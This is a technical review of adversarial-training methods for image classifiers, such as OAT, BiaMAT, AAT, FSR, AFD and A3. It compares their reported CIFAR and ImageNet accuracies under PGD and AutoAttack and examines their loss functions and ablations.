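### An objection to the proof

In *Task-Agnostic Undesirable Feature Deactivation Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, Park, Song and colleagues object that the proof assumes the network has separated the useful features from the undesirable ones before its last layer. In practice, training changes the earlier layers too. Giving an outside image equal logits for all classes places it on the boundary between the classes, and real images that share features with it may move toward that boundary.

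To check this, they trained networks without attacks and measured the average cosine similarity between the last-layer features of CIFAR-10 images from different classes. It was 0.116 for an ordinary network and 0.286 for one trained with uniform labels on LSUN, a set of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Their alternative, which pushes all last-layer features toward zero on outside images, lowered the similarity to 0.095. Clean accuracy was 94.22% for the ordinary network, 94.61% with uniform labels and 95.02% with their method.

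Uniform labels still raised clean accuracy in this test, so the benefit outweighed any harm from mixing features. Park and colleagues also combined their method with adversarial training, which raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 44.26% to 45.48%. They did not compare this combination with OAT or test it with AutoAttack, so it is unclear whether their objection matters for robustness.

### Results of OAT

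For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Lee and colleagues took their outside images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which both benchmarks come. They trained a classifier with an extra class for "none of these" and kept the million images it most confidently assigned to that class. They also tested on ten classes of ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, with the other 990 classes as outside data. All the compared networks trained with the same batch size and number of steps, so the OAT networks, which also trained on outside images, saw only half as many images from the task.

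The table shows accuracy without and with outside images, at a perturbation bound of about 8/255. CW-100 is a 100-step attack within the same bound. It replaces cross-entropy with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares logits directly.

| Task and training method | Clean | PGD-100 | CW-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 87.48% → 86.63% | 49.92% → 56.77% | 50.80% → 52.38% | 48.29% → 49.98% |
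| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 85.24% → 86.76% | 55.69% → 59.66% | 54.04% → 55.71% | 52.83% → 54.63% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 61.37% → 61.54% | 24.66% → 30.02% | 24.68% → 27.85% | 22.76% → 25.36% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 58.84% → 63.07% | 30.24% → 34.23% | 27.97% → 29.02% | 26.91% → 27.83% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, PGD | 82.80% → 81.91% | 48.77% → 59.03% | 48.86% → 54.69% | 48.34% → 53.83% |

Robust accuracy rises under every attack. The largest gain under AutoAttack is 5.5 points, on the ImageNet task. That task has fewer than 10,000 real training images, so extra data should help most there. Clean accuracy rises with TRADES but falls by almost a point in two of the three comparisons with PGD training. CutMix pastes patches from one training image into another and needs no outside images. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy to 89.35% but AutoAttack accuracy only to 49.05%.

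Much of OAT's gain under PGD disappears under AutoAttack. For the CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, OAT adds 6.9 points under PGD-100 but only 1.7 under AutoAttack. When Lee and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 1 to 5, accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 57.45% to 59.48%, while accuracy under 20 steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 52.65% to 51.24%. They suggest that outside images contain many of the features that untargeted attacks use but few of those that stronger, targeted attacks use. They take the AutoAttack results as evidence that the gains don't come from gradient masking, but the uniform labels might also make the cross-entropy gradient less useful to an attacker, which would be a mild form of gradient masking.

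The same caution applies to the claim that very different datasets share non-robust features. With house numbers from the SVHN dataset as the outside images, CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 50.41% to 53.70%. Cartoon characters and fashion products had similar effects, and all three sets lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 points. Lee and colleagues did not use AutoAttack in this comparison. *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training* later tested a smaller network with AutoAttack and reported 48.53% accuracy both with uniformly labelled house numbers and without extra images.

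Clean accuracy fell most when the classes were hard to tell apart. On ten dog breeds from ImageNet, using the other 990 classes as outside images lowered clean accuracy from 53.64% to 48.24%, while accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 16.18% to 22.09%. Lee and colleagues think shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels had already removed many of the features that distinguish the breeds. Discouraging a network from using features helps when it overfits, but can harm it when it already has too few.

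OAT can also help without adversarial training, mostly when real images are scarce. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 training images, clean accuracy rose from 65.44% to 72.49%, but with the full set it rose only from 94.46% to 95.20%.

### A second head for labelled outside images

OAT ignores any labels that come with the outside images. Saehyung Lee and Hyungyu Lee developed a successor, biased multi-domain adversarial training (BiaMAT), that uses them. As described in *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training*, the network has a shared feature extractor, a main head for the real task and an auxiliary head for the classes of a second dataset. Training works as follows:

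1. Train the main head adversarially on the real images for five passes through the data.
2. Calculate the average probability that the main head gives its top class on a batch of real images, and multiply it by a constant $\pi$ of about 0.5 to get a threshold.
3. For each auxiliary image, check the main head's top probability. If it is below the threshold, train the main head to give the image a uniform label. Otherwise, train the auxiliary head to predict the image's own label.
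4. Generate attacks against whichever loss applies to each image, and update the extractor and both heads.

The auxiliary head therefore learns correct labels for another dataset, and the main head receives the uniform labels. Adversarial training on the auxiliary task should teach the shared extractor robust features and suppress non-robust ones. As in the wrong-class designs, only the main head makes the prediction, but here the auxiliary head is not meant to absorb non-robust features.

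The analysis behind BiaMAT separates these two effects by replacing the auxiliary labels with random ones. The attack pushes non-robust features away from whatever label an image receives, so training reduces the network's reliance on them even when the label is random. The robust feature is unrelated to a random label, so its updates cancel on average. They don't cancel exactly in a small batch, so Lee and Lee replace the random labels with their average, the uniform distribution.

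### When auxiliary images hurt

To test this reasoning, Lee and Lee trained CIFAR-10 networks with each auxiliary dataset, using the dataset's own labels for all images, uniform labels for all images, or BiaMAT's selection between the two. Places365 contains photographs of scenes. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, which was 48.53% without auxiliary images.

| Auxiliary dataset | Own labels | Uniform labels | BiaMAT |
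|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 47.44% | 48.53% | 48.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.48% | 49.89% | 50.08% |
| Places365 | 48.88% | 49.24% | 49.48% |
| ImageNet | 50.33% | 49.81% | 50.78% |

Training on house numbers with their own labels lowered robust accuracy by 1.1 points. Lee and Lee attribute this to negative transfer, in which the shared extractor learns robust features, such as digit shapes, that are useless for the main task. Uniform labels avoid the problem because the network learns nothing about digits from them. For ImageNet, which includes many animals and vehicles, the dataset's own labels worked better than uniform ones. Most of these differences are small compared with the standard error of about 0.5 points, although testing every network on the same images makes the comparisons somewhat more precise.

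Uniform labels can do harm when the extra images resemble the task's images too closely. Lee and Lee selected the 100,000 ImageNet images closest to the CIFAR-10 classes and trained networks with them. OAT reached 51.54% accuracy under AutoAttack and 86.28% on clean images, while BiaMAT reached 57.01% and 88.23%. These networks seem to have used TRADES, which scored 53.93% without extra images, so OAT made the network less robust. The toy model doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the robust feature has mean zero on outside images. If many of the extra images show dogs and trucks, uniform labels train the network to ignore features it needs to recognize those classes.

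BiaMAT's selection is meant to avoid both problems. With ImageNet as the auxiliary dataset, about 85% of images in airplane classes and 59% in dog classes passed the threshold, compared with 29% in classes unrelated to CIFAR-10. Grey whale images passed 75% of the time, probably because the whales appear against the same sea background as ships.

The selection itself adds only 0.1 to 0.5 points of robust accuracy over the better of the two simpler options. The result also depends on $\pi$. For ImageNet, AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 49.85% to 50.78% across six values of $\pi$, and the table gives the highest. Using ImageNet's own labels for every image gave 50.33%, near the middle of that range. The choice of $\pi$ matters more with TRADES, where accuracy ranged from 54.04% to 56.64%.

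BiaMAT preserves clean accuracy better than OAT. With ImageNet as the auxiliary dataset, BiaMAT raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.37% to 88.75% with PGD training and from 85.85% to 88.03% with TRADES. On CIFAR-100, adding BiaMAT to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 62.04% to 65.82% and AutoAttack accuracy from 28.82% to 31.87%. Training with BiaMAT took about 1.7 times as long with PGD and twice as long with TRADES.

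These gains may come more from useful extra images than from the second head. When Lee and Lee instead used an existing classifier to assign the 100,000 selected ImageNet images to the ten CIFAR-10 classes, AutoAttack accuracy was 56.56%, only 0.45 points below BiaMAT on the same images, and clean accuracy was 86.87%. A method that trains on synthetic images reached 57.62% under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was 85.07%.

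More auxiliary data did not always help. Adding Places365 to ImageNet lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.78% to 49.58%. Lee and Lee suspected that less relevant images dilute small training batches and tested this in ordinary training by adding noisy images to a clean set. The noisy images slightly raised test error with batches of 128 or 256 images but lowered it with batches of 384 or more.

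## Branches trained on a single wrong class

Unlike OAT and BiaMAT, which add images from outside the task, three other designs use only the task's own images. They train an auxiliary output on one particular wrong class. If an attack makes a network mistake a photograph of a dog for a cat, these designs train the auxiliary output to predict "cat" and the main output to predict "dog". The uniform wrong-class target would give "cat" the same probability as every other wrong class.

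Three designs train an auxiliary output on a single wrong class: Adversarial Asymmetric Training (AAT), Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR) and Adversarial Fine-tuning via Disentanglement (AFD). All three assume that when an attack makes a network classify a picture of a dog as a cat, the attacked picture contains real features of cats, which the auxiliary output can pick up. Ilyas and colleagues showed that attacks on ordinary networks add such features. The perturbations in adversarial training could be different because the attacks target a network that is becoming robust.

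### Features of the mistaken class

In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption on a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. They took the network after 60 passes through the data and after 1,000, and attacked the training images with PGD-20. They kept the attacked images that the network misclassified and relabelled each one with the class the network had predicted. Then they trained the same network on these images for 30 more passes, without further attacks.

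Accuracy on clean test images settled above 55% from both starting points. With random labels, it fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. The paper concludes that the attacked images contain non-robust features of the mistaken class.

The wrong classes that an untargeted attack produces are not random, so a dog's robust features might also help to predict the label "cat". Wang and colleagues argue that this could only lower the measured accuracy, because a network that learned to predict "cat" from those features would misclassify clean images of dogs.

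Their control does not rule out that the network kept much of its earlier clean accuracy because the extra training changed it very little. The new labels were the network's own predictions, so its error on the relabelled set was close to zero before that training began. Random labels contradict the network's predictions, so training on them would destroy its earlier accuracy. Training a fresh network would avoid this problem, but the fresh networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on perturbations made against a robust network did much worse. Attacks on a robust network probably add some features of the mistaken class, but far fewer than attacks on an ordinary network.

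The size of the perturbations also matters. Wang and colleagues used a bound of 16/255, twice the 8/255 used in training. After 1,000 passes, the network correctly classified 94.67% of training images attacked at 8/255, leaving fewer than 2,700 mistakes to learn from. An auxiliary output trained only on successful attacks against such a network would eventually run short of examples.

The features of the mistaken class in adversarial examples also fade as training goes on. Developers usually lower the learning rate late in training, and Wang and colleagues found that the network then starts memorising its adversarial examples. Suppose a training picture of a dog carries non-robust features of cats. To fit the label "dog", the network learns to associate those cat features with "dog". An attacker can then make the network classify a clean test image of a cat as "dog" by strengthening features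 the image already has. To check this, Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples against later versions of the network and tested them on the version from pass 60. As training continued, the pass-60 version classified fewer and fewer of them as the mistaken class.

This account provides a reason for the three designs that their inventors did not state, since an auxiliary output labelled "cat" would counter the false association between cat features and dogs. But it also means that late in training, the mistaken class may not reliably indicate which features are in the image.

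### Why one wrong class gives a stronger signal

In the simplified model with one robust and one non-robust feature, a branch with a uniform target gains almost nothing from the non-robust feature of an attacked image. The table compares this branch with one whose target is the class that the attack produced. It shows how much each feature alone can lower the loss, assuming ten equally common classes and an attack that picks the wrong class at random.

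| Branch target | Robust feature | Non-robust feature |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the wrong classes | 0.105 | 0.0007 |
| The class the attack produced | 0.105 | 2.303 |

The robust feature is equally useful in both cases because it only rules out the true class. The non-robust feature is more than 3,000 times as useful when the target is the class that the attack produced, because it then fully determines the target.

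Real attacks produce some wrong classes more often than others, which makes the robust feature more useful. If 60% of attacked dog images were classified as cats and the rest were spread evenly over the other eight classes, and every class followed a similar pattern, the robust feature would lower the loss by 0.80, about a third of the possible reduction. A branch could achieve this by learning rules such as answering "cat" whenever it recognises a dog. Wang and colleagues found that attacks led to nearly the same wrong classes on training and test images, so such rules would carry over to test images.

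### Adversarial Asymmetric Training

*Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* introduced AAT in 2020. The first author, Yifei Wang, later led the 2023 experiment. AAT uses two complete feature extractors of the same design, one for a robust representation $z_r$ and one for a non-robust representation $z_n$. A small classifier $f$ reads both, and replacing either with zeros gives three outputs:

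$$h_s = f([z_r, z_n]), \qquad h_r = f([z_r, 0]), \qquad h_n = f([0, z_n])$$

The standard output $h_s$ uses everything, $h_r$ only the robust representation, and $h_n$ only the non-robust one. For each clean image $x$, the developer runs PGD against $h_s$ to get $x'_s$. If the attack succeeds, $\hat y_s$ is the wrong class that $h_s$ now returns. With $\ell$ for cross-entropy, the total loss is

$$\ell(h_s(x), y) + \ell(h_r(x), y) + \ell(h_n(x), y) + \ell(h_r(x'_s), y) + \ell(h_n(x'_s), \hat y_s)$$

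If the attack fails, the last two terms drop out. The first three terms are the same for both representations, which are trained differently only on the attacked image. The robust output must predict "dog" before and after the attack, while the non-robust output must change its prediction from "dog" to "cat".

A variant called AAT++ also attacks the other two outputs directly and adds two terms:

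$$\ell(h_r(x'_r), y) + \ell(h_n(x'_n), \hat y_n)$$

The first is ordinary adversarial training of the robust output. The second labels each successful attack on the non-robust output with the wrong class that output already predicts, which trains it to be more confident in its mistakes.

The wrong-class terms update the non-robust extractor and the shared classifier. They do not update the robust extractor, because zeros replace its features in the classifier's input, so they can affect the robust output only through the classifier. Both extractors remain after training, which makes the system about twice the size of an ordinary network and lets it return any of the three outputs.

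The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for a WideResNet-34 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The baseline is adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. The attack is PGD-20 against the same output used for prediction.

| Output | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained network | 90.0% | 39.9% |
| AAT, standard output | 95.2% | 0.0% |
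| AAT, robust output | 91.1% | 21.7% |
| AAT++, standard output | 94.1% | 9.8% |
| AAT++, robust output | 88.7% | 39.9% |

No single AAT output improves on the baseline in both clean accuracy and robustness. AAT++ reaches 94.1% on clean images and 39.9% under attack, but with different outputs. Someone who trained an ordinary network and a robust one separately could likewise choose between 95.1% on clean images and 39.9% under attack.

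Comparing the robust and non-robust outputs is one way to detect attacks. If they disagree, the system treats the image as adversarial and returns the robust answer. On an equal mix of clean images and images attacked through the standard output, this rule was right 68.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It raised classification accuracy from 67.1% to 69.1%. An attacker who knew the rule could try to make both outputs give the same wrong class.

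In the published ablation, the three clean-image terms alone produced no separation. Adding the two terms for $x'_s$ produced separation, but they were added together, so the ablation does not isolate the effect of the wrong label. The robustness seems to come from the ordinary adversarial-training term, since robust accuracy was 21.7% without the two extra terms of AAT++ and 39.9% with them.

The wrong-class terms made the non-robust output more fragile on the larger network, a WideResNet, but not on a ResNet-18. Under a much weaker attack, with a total Euclidean length of 0.3, an ordinary WideResNet kept 33.8% accuracy, the non-robust output of AAT kept 25.0% and that of AAT++ kept 5.3%. With a ResNet-18, the figures were 35.1%, 22.1% and 28.2%, so the extra terms increased the non-robust output's accuracy, although they were meant to reduce it.

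AAT also explains how keeping a non-robust representation could help on clean images. In its example, each of seven independent features indicates the correct one of two classes 80% of the time. Three features are large, and four are so small that an attack can reverse them. A majority vote of all seven is right 96.7% of the time on clean data but always wrong under attack, while a majority vote of the three large ones is right 89.6% of the time in both cases. (The paper gives 94.4% and 88.0%, which do not match the binomial formula.) A design that removes its auxiliary branch after training loses the extra seven points, because they depend on including the small features in the vote.

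### Feature Separation and Recalibration

FSR has no second extractor. Kim, Cho and colleagues, in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, insert a module into an ordinary network, usually near the end, and divide the activations it receives into two parts. Activations are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The module works on an attacked image as follows:

1. A small network, the Separation Net, gives each activation in $f$ a robustness score $r$.
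2. The module turns the scores into a mask $m$ with values between 0 and 1, and splits the activations into $f^+ = m \otimes f$ and $f^- = (1-m) \otimes f$, where $\otimes$ multiplies element by element.
3. Another small network, the Recalibration Net $R$, computes a correction to the non-robust part, giving $\tilde f^- = f^- + (1-m) \otimes R(f^-)$.
4. The module passes the sum $f^+ + \tilde f^-$ to the next layer.

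A mask of exact zeros and ones would block gradients, which could cause gradient masking. Kim and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation with random noise, and their formula simplifies to

$$m = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r + g_1 - g_2}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the noise and $\tau = 0.1$. At inference the two noise values are equal and cancel, so $m = \sigma(10r)$. A score of 0.3 gives a mask value of 0.95, and a score of −0.3 gives 0.05.

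To train the mask, Kim and colleagues attach a small auxiliary classifier that reads each part separately. If $p^+$, $p^-$ and $\tilde p^-$ are its outputs for $f^+$, $f^-$ and $\tilde f^-$, the separation and recalibration losses are

$$L_{\text{sep}} = -\log p^+_y - \log p^-_{y'}, \qquad L_{\text{rec}} = -\log \tilde p^-_y$$

The label $y'$ is the wrong class to which the whole network gives the highest probability. This is the network's prediction if the attack succeeded and its second most probable class if the attack failed, so unlike AAT, FSR trains on a wrong class for every image. The total loss is the ordinary adversarial training loss plus $L_{\text{sep}}$ and $L_{\text{rec}}$, each with a weight of 1.

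The module trains jointly with the rest of the network, so the wrong-class term updates the auxiliary classifier, the Separation Net and all the layers before it. Those earlier layers receive one gradient that favours features of the true class and another that favours features of a wrong class. The mask determines which activations each gradient affects.

At inference, the Separation Net and the Recalibration Net both stay, and only the auxiliary classifier becomes unnecessary. For a ResNet-18 the module adds about 11% to the number of weights and 4% to the computation. Because $f^+$ and $f^-$ add up to $f$, the output of the module is

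$$f + (1-m) \otimes R(f^-)$$

FSR therefore keeps all the original activations in the prediction and adds a correction to those the mask marks as non-robust.

Kim and colleagues added FSR to three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, including MART, which puts extra emphasis on misclassified images. The table gives accuracy without and with FSR for a ResNet-18 at a perturbation bound of 8/255.

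| Training method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.02% → 81.46% | 48.22% → 52.47% | 44.11% → 46.41% |
| TRADES | 86.31% → 84.49% | 50.74% → 52.27% | 46.81% → 48.45% |
| MART | 82.73% → 83.28% | 50.88% → 54.80% | 44.27% → 46.55% |

AutoAttack accuracy rises by about two points in each case, but clean accuracy falls in two of the three. TRADES without FSR is more accurate than PGD training with FSR, both on clean images and under AutoAttack. The paper's headline gain of up to 8.57 points comes from TRADES on house-number images, tested with PGD-20. When Kim and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under four different gradient attacks, the gain for TRADES on the same dataset was 4.83 points.

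The FSR paper attributes the loss of clean accuracy to the mask. A clean image contains no malicious activations, but the module still marks some activations as non-robust and changes them, which can erase useful information. FSR thus mostly trades clean accuracy for robustness, rather than recovering the accuracy lost in adversarial training.

The ablation removes either stage from the network trained with PGD:

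| Version | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| No FSR | 48.22% | 44.11% |
| Recalibration only | 50.71% | 45.47% |
| Separation only | 50.06% | 44.96% |
| Full FSR | 52.47% | 46.41% |

In the recalibration-only version, the module corrects all the activations, with no mask and no separation loss. Removing the mask, the wrong-class term and the true-class term for $f^+$ together lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.94 points. The wrong-class term may account for only part of that drop, and each figure has a standard error of about half a point. The recalibration-only version keeps more than half of FSR's gain without using any wrong labels.

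Kim and colleagues also tested what the two parts contain by passing only one of them to the later layers of the finished network. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 45.82% with the robust part, 28.39% with the non-robust part and 44.52% with the recalibrated non-robust part. The split clearly separates activations by how much they help under attack. But the non-robust part was trained to indicate a wrong class, and its accuracy is still nearly three times that of guessing, so it contains a good deal of information about the true class.

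That remaining information probably explains how recalibration works. The Recalibration Net receives only $f^-$ and must produce features of a dog from it. If $f^-$ indicated only "cat", the network could do little more than guess which animals attacks tend to turn into cats. Kim and colleagues describe the result as recovering useful cues. In one picture of a horse, the robust part responds to a leg and the recalibrated part to the body. A horse's body is not a fragile texture, which suggests that the mask had put some robust features in the non-robust part.

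### Adversarial Fine-tuning via Disentanglement

AFD comes closest to an auxiliary branch that developers remove after training. In *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) start with a network trained on clean images and fine-tune it on adversarial examples for 20 passes through the data, which requires much less computation than adversarial training from scratch. They noticed that in earlier fine-tuning methods, the network's features for clean and adversarial images grow further apart during training. They attribute this to features that the perturbation has confused, and try to model these features so that they can remove them.

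For this, they put two linear blocks, $D_1$ and $D_2$, between the feature extractor $g$ and the final linear classifier $\omega$. Each block multiplies the features by a square matrix:

$$f_1 = D_1\, g(x'), \qquad f_2 = D_2\, g(x')$$

The main prediction comes from $f_1$, and $f_2$ is meant to hold the confused features. Training uses three losses:

$$L_1 = \ell(\omega f_2,\, y'), \qquad L_2 = -d(f_1, f_2), \qquad L_3 = \ell(\omega f_1,\, y) + \gamma\, d(f_1, g_0(x))$$

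$y'$ is the wrong class with the highest score in the main prediction $\omega f_1$, and $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity between two sets of features. The extractor $g_0$ is a frozen copy from the original network, applied to the clean image. $L_1$ trains $f_2$ to indicate $y'$, $L_2$ pushes $f_1$ away from $f_2$, and $L_3$ trains $f_1$ to indicate the true class and to resemble the clean features. The total loss is $0.05\,L_1 + 0.25\,L_2 + L_3$. The weight $\gamma$ on the clean-feature term in $L_3$ is usually 25, which is 100 times the weight of the push away from $f_2$.

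Zhou and colleagues let $L_1$ update only $D_2$, because they expect learning the confused features to harm the extractor. $L_2$ and $L_3$ update everything except $D_2$, and $L_2$ treats $f_2$ as fixed. The wrong label therefore affects the main network only indirectly, by giving $f_1$ a direction to avoid.

After training, the developer deletes $D_2$ and multiplies $D_1$ into the final classifier. The finished network has the same architecture and size as the original, with no mask or extra module that could interfere with an attack's gradients. This makes AutoAttack results easier to trust here than for a defence with unusual layers.

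The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, including the ablation. The disentangler consists of the two blocks with $L_1$ and $L_2$, and alignment is the last part of $L_3$.

| Training method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training from the start | 84.43% | 48.82% | 43.68% |
| TRADES from the start | 82.37% | 53.27% | 48.52% |
| Fine-tuning only | 83.93% | 51.40% | 45.48% |
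| Fine-tuning with alignment | 84.61% | 51.71% | 46.81% |
| Fine-tuning with disentangler | 84.63% | 52.68% | 46.88% |
| AFD (both) | 84.88% | 52.70% | 47.40% |

AFD improves on PGD adversarial training in every column, but fine-tuning alone accounts for almost half of its gain under AutoAttack. Adding the disentangler to plain fine-tuning raises clean accuracy by 0.70 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.40. Once alignment is in place, adding the disentangler raises them by only 0.27 and 0.59 points, which are close to the smallest differences a test set of 10,000 images can detect.

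The gains are larger with a WideResNet-34-10. AFD reached 88.08% clean accuracy and 51.62% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 87.42% and 48.49% for fine-tuning alone and 86.35% and 45.81% for PGD adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, AFD raised the ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 59.09% with PGD training to 65.69%, and its AutoAttack accuracy from 20.67% to 23.05%.

The baselines that were adversarially trained from the start may be weak, however. Zhou and colleagues report results for every network after the last pass, and by the end of long adversarial training a network has usually lost some robustness because it has memorised adversarial examples. Huang and colleagues' adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 was more robust under AutoAttack than the one fine-tuned with AFD, though less accurate on clean images. Fine-tuning is still much quicker. On the ResNet-18, AFD took 1,510 seconds,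 including training the original network, while PGD adversarial training took 4,440.

No run removes only $L_1$. Without $L_1$, $D_2$ would stay at its random starting values, and $L_2$ would push the main features away from an arbitrary direction. If accuracy stayed the same in such a run, the wrong label would be irrelevant to it.

$L_1$ and $L_2$ might help for a simpler reason. The same classifier $\omega$ scores both $f_1$ and $f_2$. Training $f_2$ to indicate "cat" turns it toward the direction that raises the "cat" score, and turning $f_1$ away from $f_2$ then lowers the "cat" score in the main prediction. The two losses may just widen the gap between the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class. A developer could get a similar effect by penalising that wrong class's score directly, without a second block or any claim about separate features.

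Zhou and colleagues support the claim of separation by comparing the accuracy of $f_1$ and $f_2$ on clean images. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $f_1$ scored 84.88% and $f_2$ scored 39.05%. On CIFAR-100, the scores were much closer, at 65.69% and 58.17%. They attribute the smaller gap to the difficulty of separating so many classes in small images with a linear block.

But a block that relied on non-robust features should often classify clean images correctly, because those features still indicate "dog" on a clean picture of a dog. In AAT, the non-robust output scored about 94% on clean images, although it also trained on their true labels. A better test of $D_2$ would measure how often it predicts the class that the attack produced when given attacked images, especially for attacks made against a different network. A block that copied the runner-up from the main prediction would do badly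 on this test.

### Rejecting the true class without naming another

A training method can also push a branch away from the true class without choosing a wrong one. In *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, the non-robust encoder learns the true label on clean images. On attacked images, the developer reverses the sign of its gradient, so that training lowers the probability of the true class. In effect, this minimises $\log p_y$, and each step changes the logits in proportion to

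$$\Delta z_y = -(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_k = p_k \ \text{ for each wrong class } k$$

Each wrong class's logit rises in proportion to the probability the class already has. If the true class is "dog" and the branch gives probabilities of 0.1 to "dog", 0.82 to "cat" and 0.01 to each other class, a step lowers the "dog" logit by 0.9 units and raises the "cat" logit by 0.82 and each of the others by 0.01. The reversed loss has no target class, but the leading wrong class keeps gaining, so the branch tends toward the same confident "cat" prediction that AAT trains for. A uniform target would lower the "cat" logit instead. The reversed loss also has no minimum, so it keeps pushing the logits indefinitely, and the push is weak when the branch is most confident in the true class.

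On CIFAR-10, this method scored 83.52% on clean images and 53.64% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training scored 86.19% and 44.04%, and TRADES scored 83.50% and 52.70%. The training also varied the perturbation bound between 8 and 12 and changed the number of attack steps from batch to batch, so the reversed gradient is only one possible source of the gain.

### When the likeliest wrong class keeps changing

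Training on a single wrong class gives a branch a strong signal only if that class is well chosen. FSR and AFD take $y'$ from the current main prediction, which changes as the network learns. For a picture of a dog, $y'$ may be "cat" in one pass through the data and "deer" in the next. If the branch cannot predict which of the two will come next, it does best by giving each a probability of 0.5. Its loss then stays at 0.693, and each step still pushes the two logits in opposite directions with a gradient of magnitude 0.5, which a later step reverses.

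If the runner-up varied evenly across all nine wrong classes, training on it would be a noisy version of training toward the uniform target. Using the uniform target directly would remove the noise. It also needs no prediction from the main branch, so it works in the first passes, when the network's runner-up is close to arbitrary. The uniform target also doesn't assign a single wrong class to an image on which the attack failed, whereas FSR and AFD give that image a label such as "cat" even if the perturbation added no cat features.

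How much this matters depends on how often the most likely wrong class changes. For many images it probably stays the same, since Li and colleagues often saw attacks lead to that class. The case for a uniform target is stronger late in training, when the mistaken class is less informative about the features in the image.

In AFD, a uniform target would also change what the main features avoid. With $y'$ as the target, $L_2$ mainly pushes down the current rival, and an attacker can switch to the next one. With a uniform target, $f_2$ would shift toward giving "dog" a low score and the nine wrong classes equal scores. Pushing $f_1$ the opposite way would raise "dog" against all nine at once. This direction would stay the same from one pass to the next, but the ordinary classification loss already pushes $f_1$ in nearly the same direction, so the second block might add very little.

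## Amplified activations as a negative reference

A reversed loss pushes an output away from the true class without limit. Activation Amplification and Attenuation (A3), a module that Gonçalves and colleagues published in June 2026, limits this push. It makes two copies of a network's activations. It shrinks one copy, some channels much more than others, and the network uses this copy to make its prediction. It enlarges the other copy, which serves only in training, as an example of what the prediction should not resemble. Both copies pass through the same later layers and the same final classifier, so A3 has no auxiliary branch with its own weights.

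### The scaling rule

In a ResNet-18, the module sits after the last block of convolutional layers, where there are 512 channels. A channel is a grid of activations that respond to one pattern at different places in the image. The module treats each channel as a unit:

1. Average each channel over the image, then multiply the 512 averages by a learned square matrix to get one score per channel.
2. Turn the scores into a mask $m$, with a value near 0 or 1 for each channel, using the same noisy approximation as FSR.
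3. Add up the magnitudes of all the activations to get $s_1$, and add them up again with each channel weighted by its mask value to get $s_2$.
4. Compute a factor $f$ and a scale $S_c$ for each channel $c$:

$$f = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}, \qquad S_c = f\,m_c + (1-f)(1-m_c)$$

The two copies differ only in a sign:

$$z_{\text{att}} = z\,(1-S), \qquad z_{\text{amp}} = z\,(1+S)$$

If the magnitudes sum to 1,000 and the channels with a mask value of 1 account for 500 of that, $f$ is 0.90. The attenuated copy multiplies the masked channels by 0.10 and the others by 0.90, while the amplified copy multiplies them by 1.90 and 1.10, respectively.

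The logarithm makes the difference between channels large. In this example, the masked channels shrink more than the others as long as they hold at least 3.1% of the total magnitude. If $f$ were $s_2/s_1$, it would be 0.5 here, and every channel would shrink by half.

Gonçalves and colleagues adapted the rule from methods that detect unfamiliar images by scaling a network's activations. Those methods select the largest activations, but gradients pass poorly through that selection, so A3 uses a learned mask instead. The matrix adds 2.4% to the number of weights in a ResNet-18, compared with 11% for FSR.

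### The ranking and contrastive losses

The ranking loss compares the cross-entropy of the two copies:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(\mathrm{CE}(p_{\text{att}}^{\text{adv}}, y) - \mathrm{CE}(p_{\text{amp}}, y),\; 0\big)$$

This is a hinge loss, so it stays at zero once the condition holds. Because cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, the difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the amplified copy's true-class probability to the attenuated copy's. If the amplified copy gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and the attenuated copy gives it 0.6, the loss is $\ln 1.5$, or 0.405. The loss reaches zero when the two probabilities are equal, so the amplified copy can still give "dog" a probability of 0.6.

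The formula marks only the attenuated output as coming from the attacked image. The amplified output apparently comes from the clean one.

The contrastive loss uses cosine similarity, which measures whether two sets of logits point in the same direction regardless of their size. Let $s_+$ be the similarity between the attenuated logits of the attacked and clean images, and $s_-$ the similarity between the attenuated logits of the attacked image and the amplified logits. The loss is

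$$L_{\text{cl}} = -\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+e^{s_-/\tau}} = \log\big(1+e^{(s_- - s_+)/\tau}\big), \qquad \tau = 10$$

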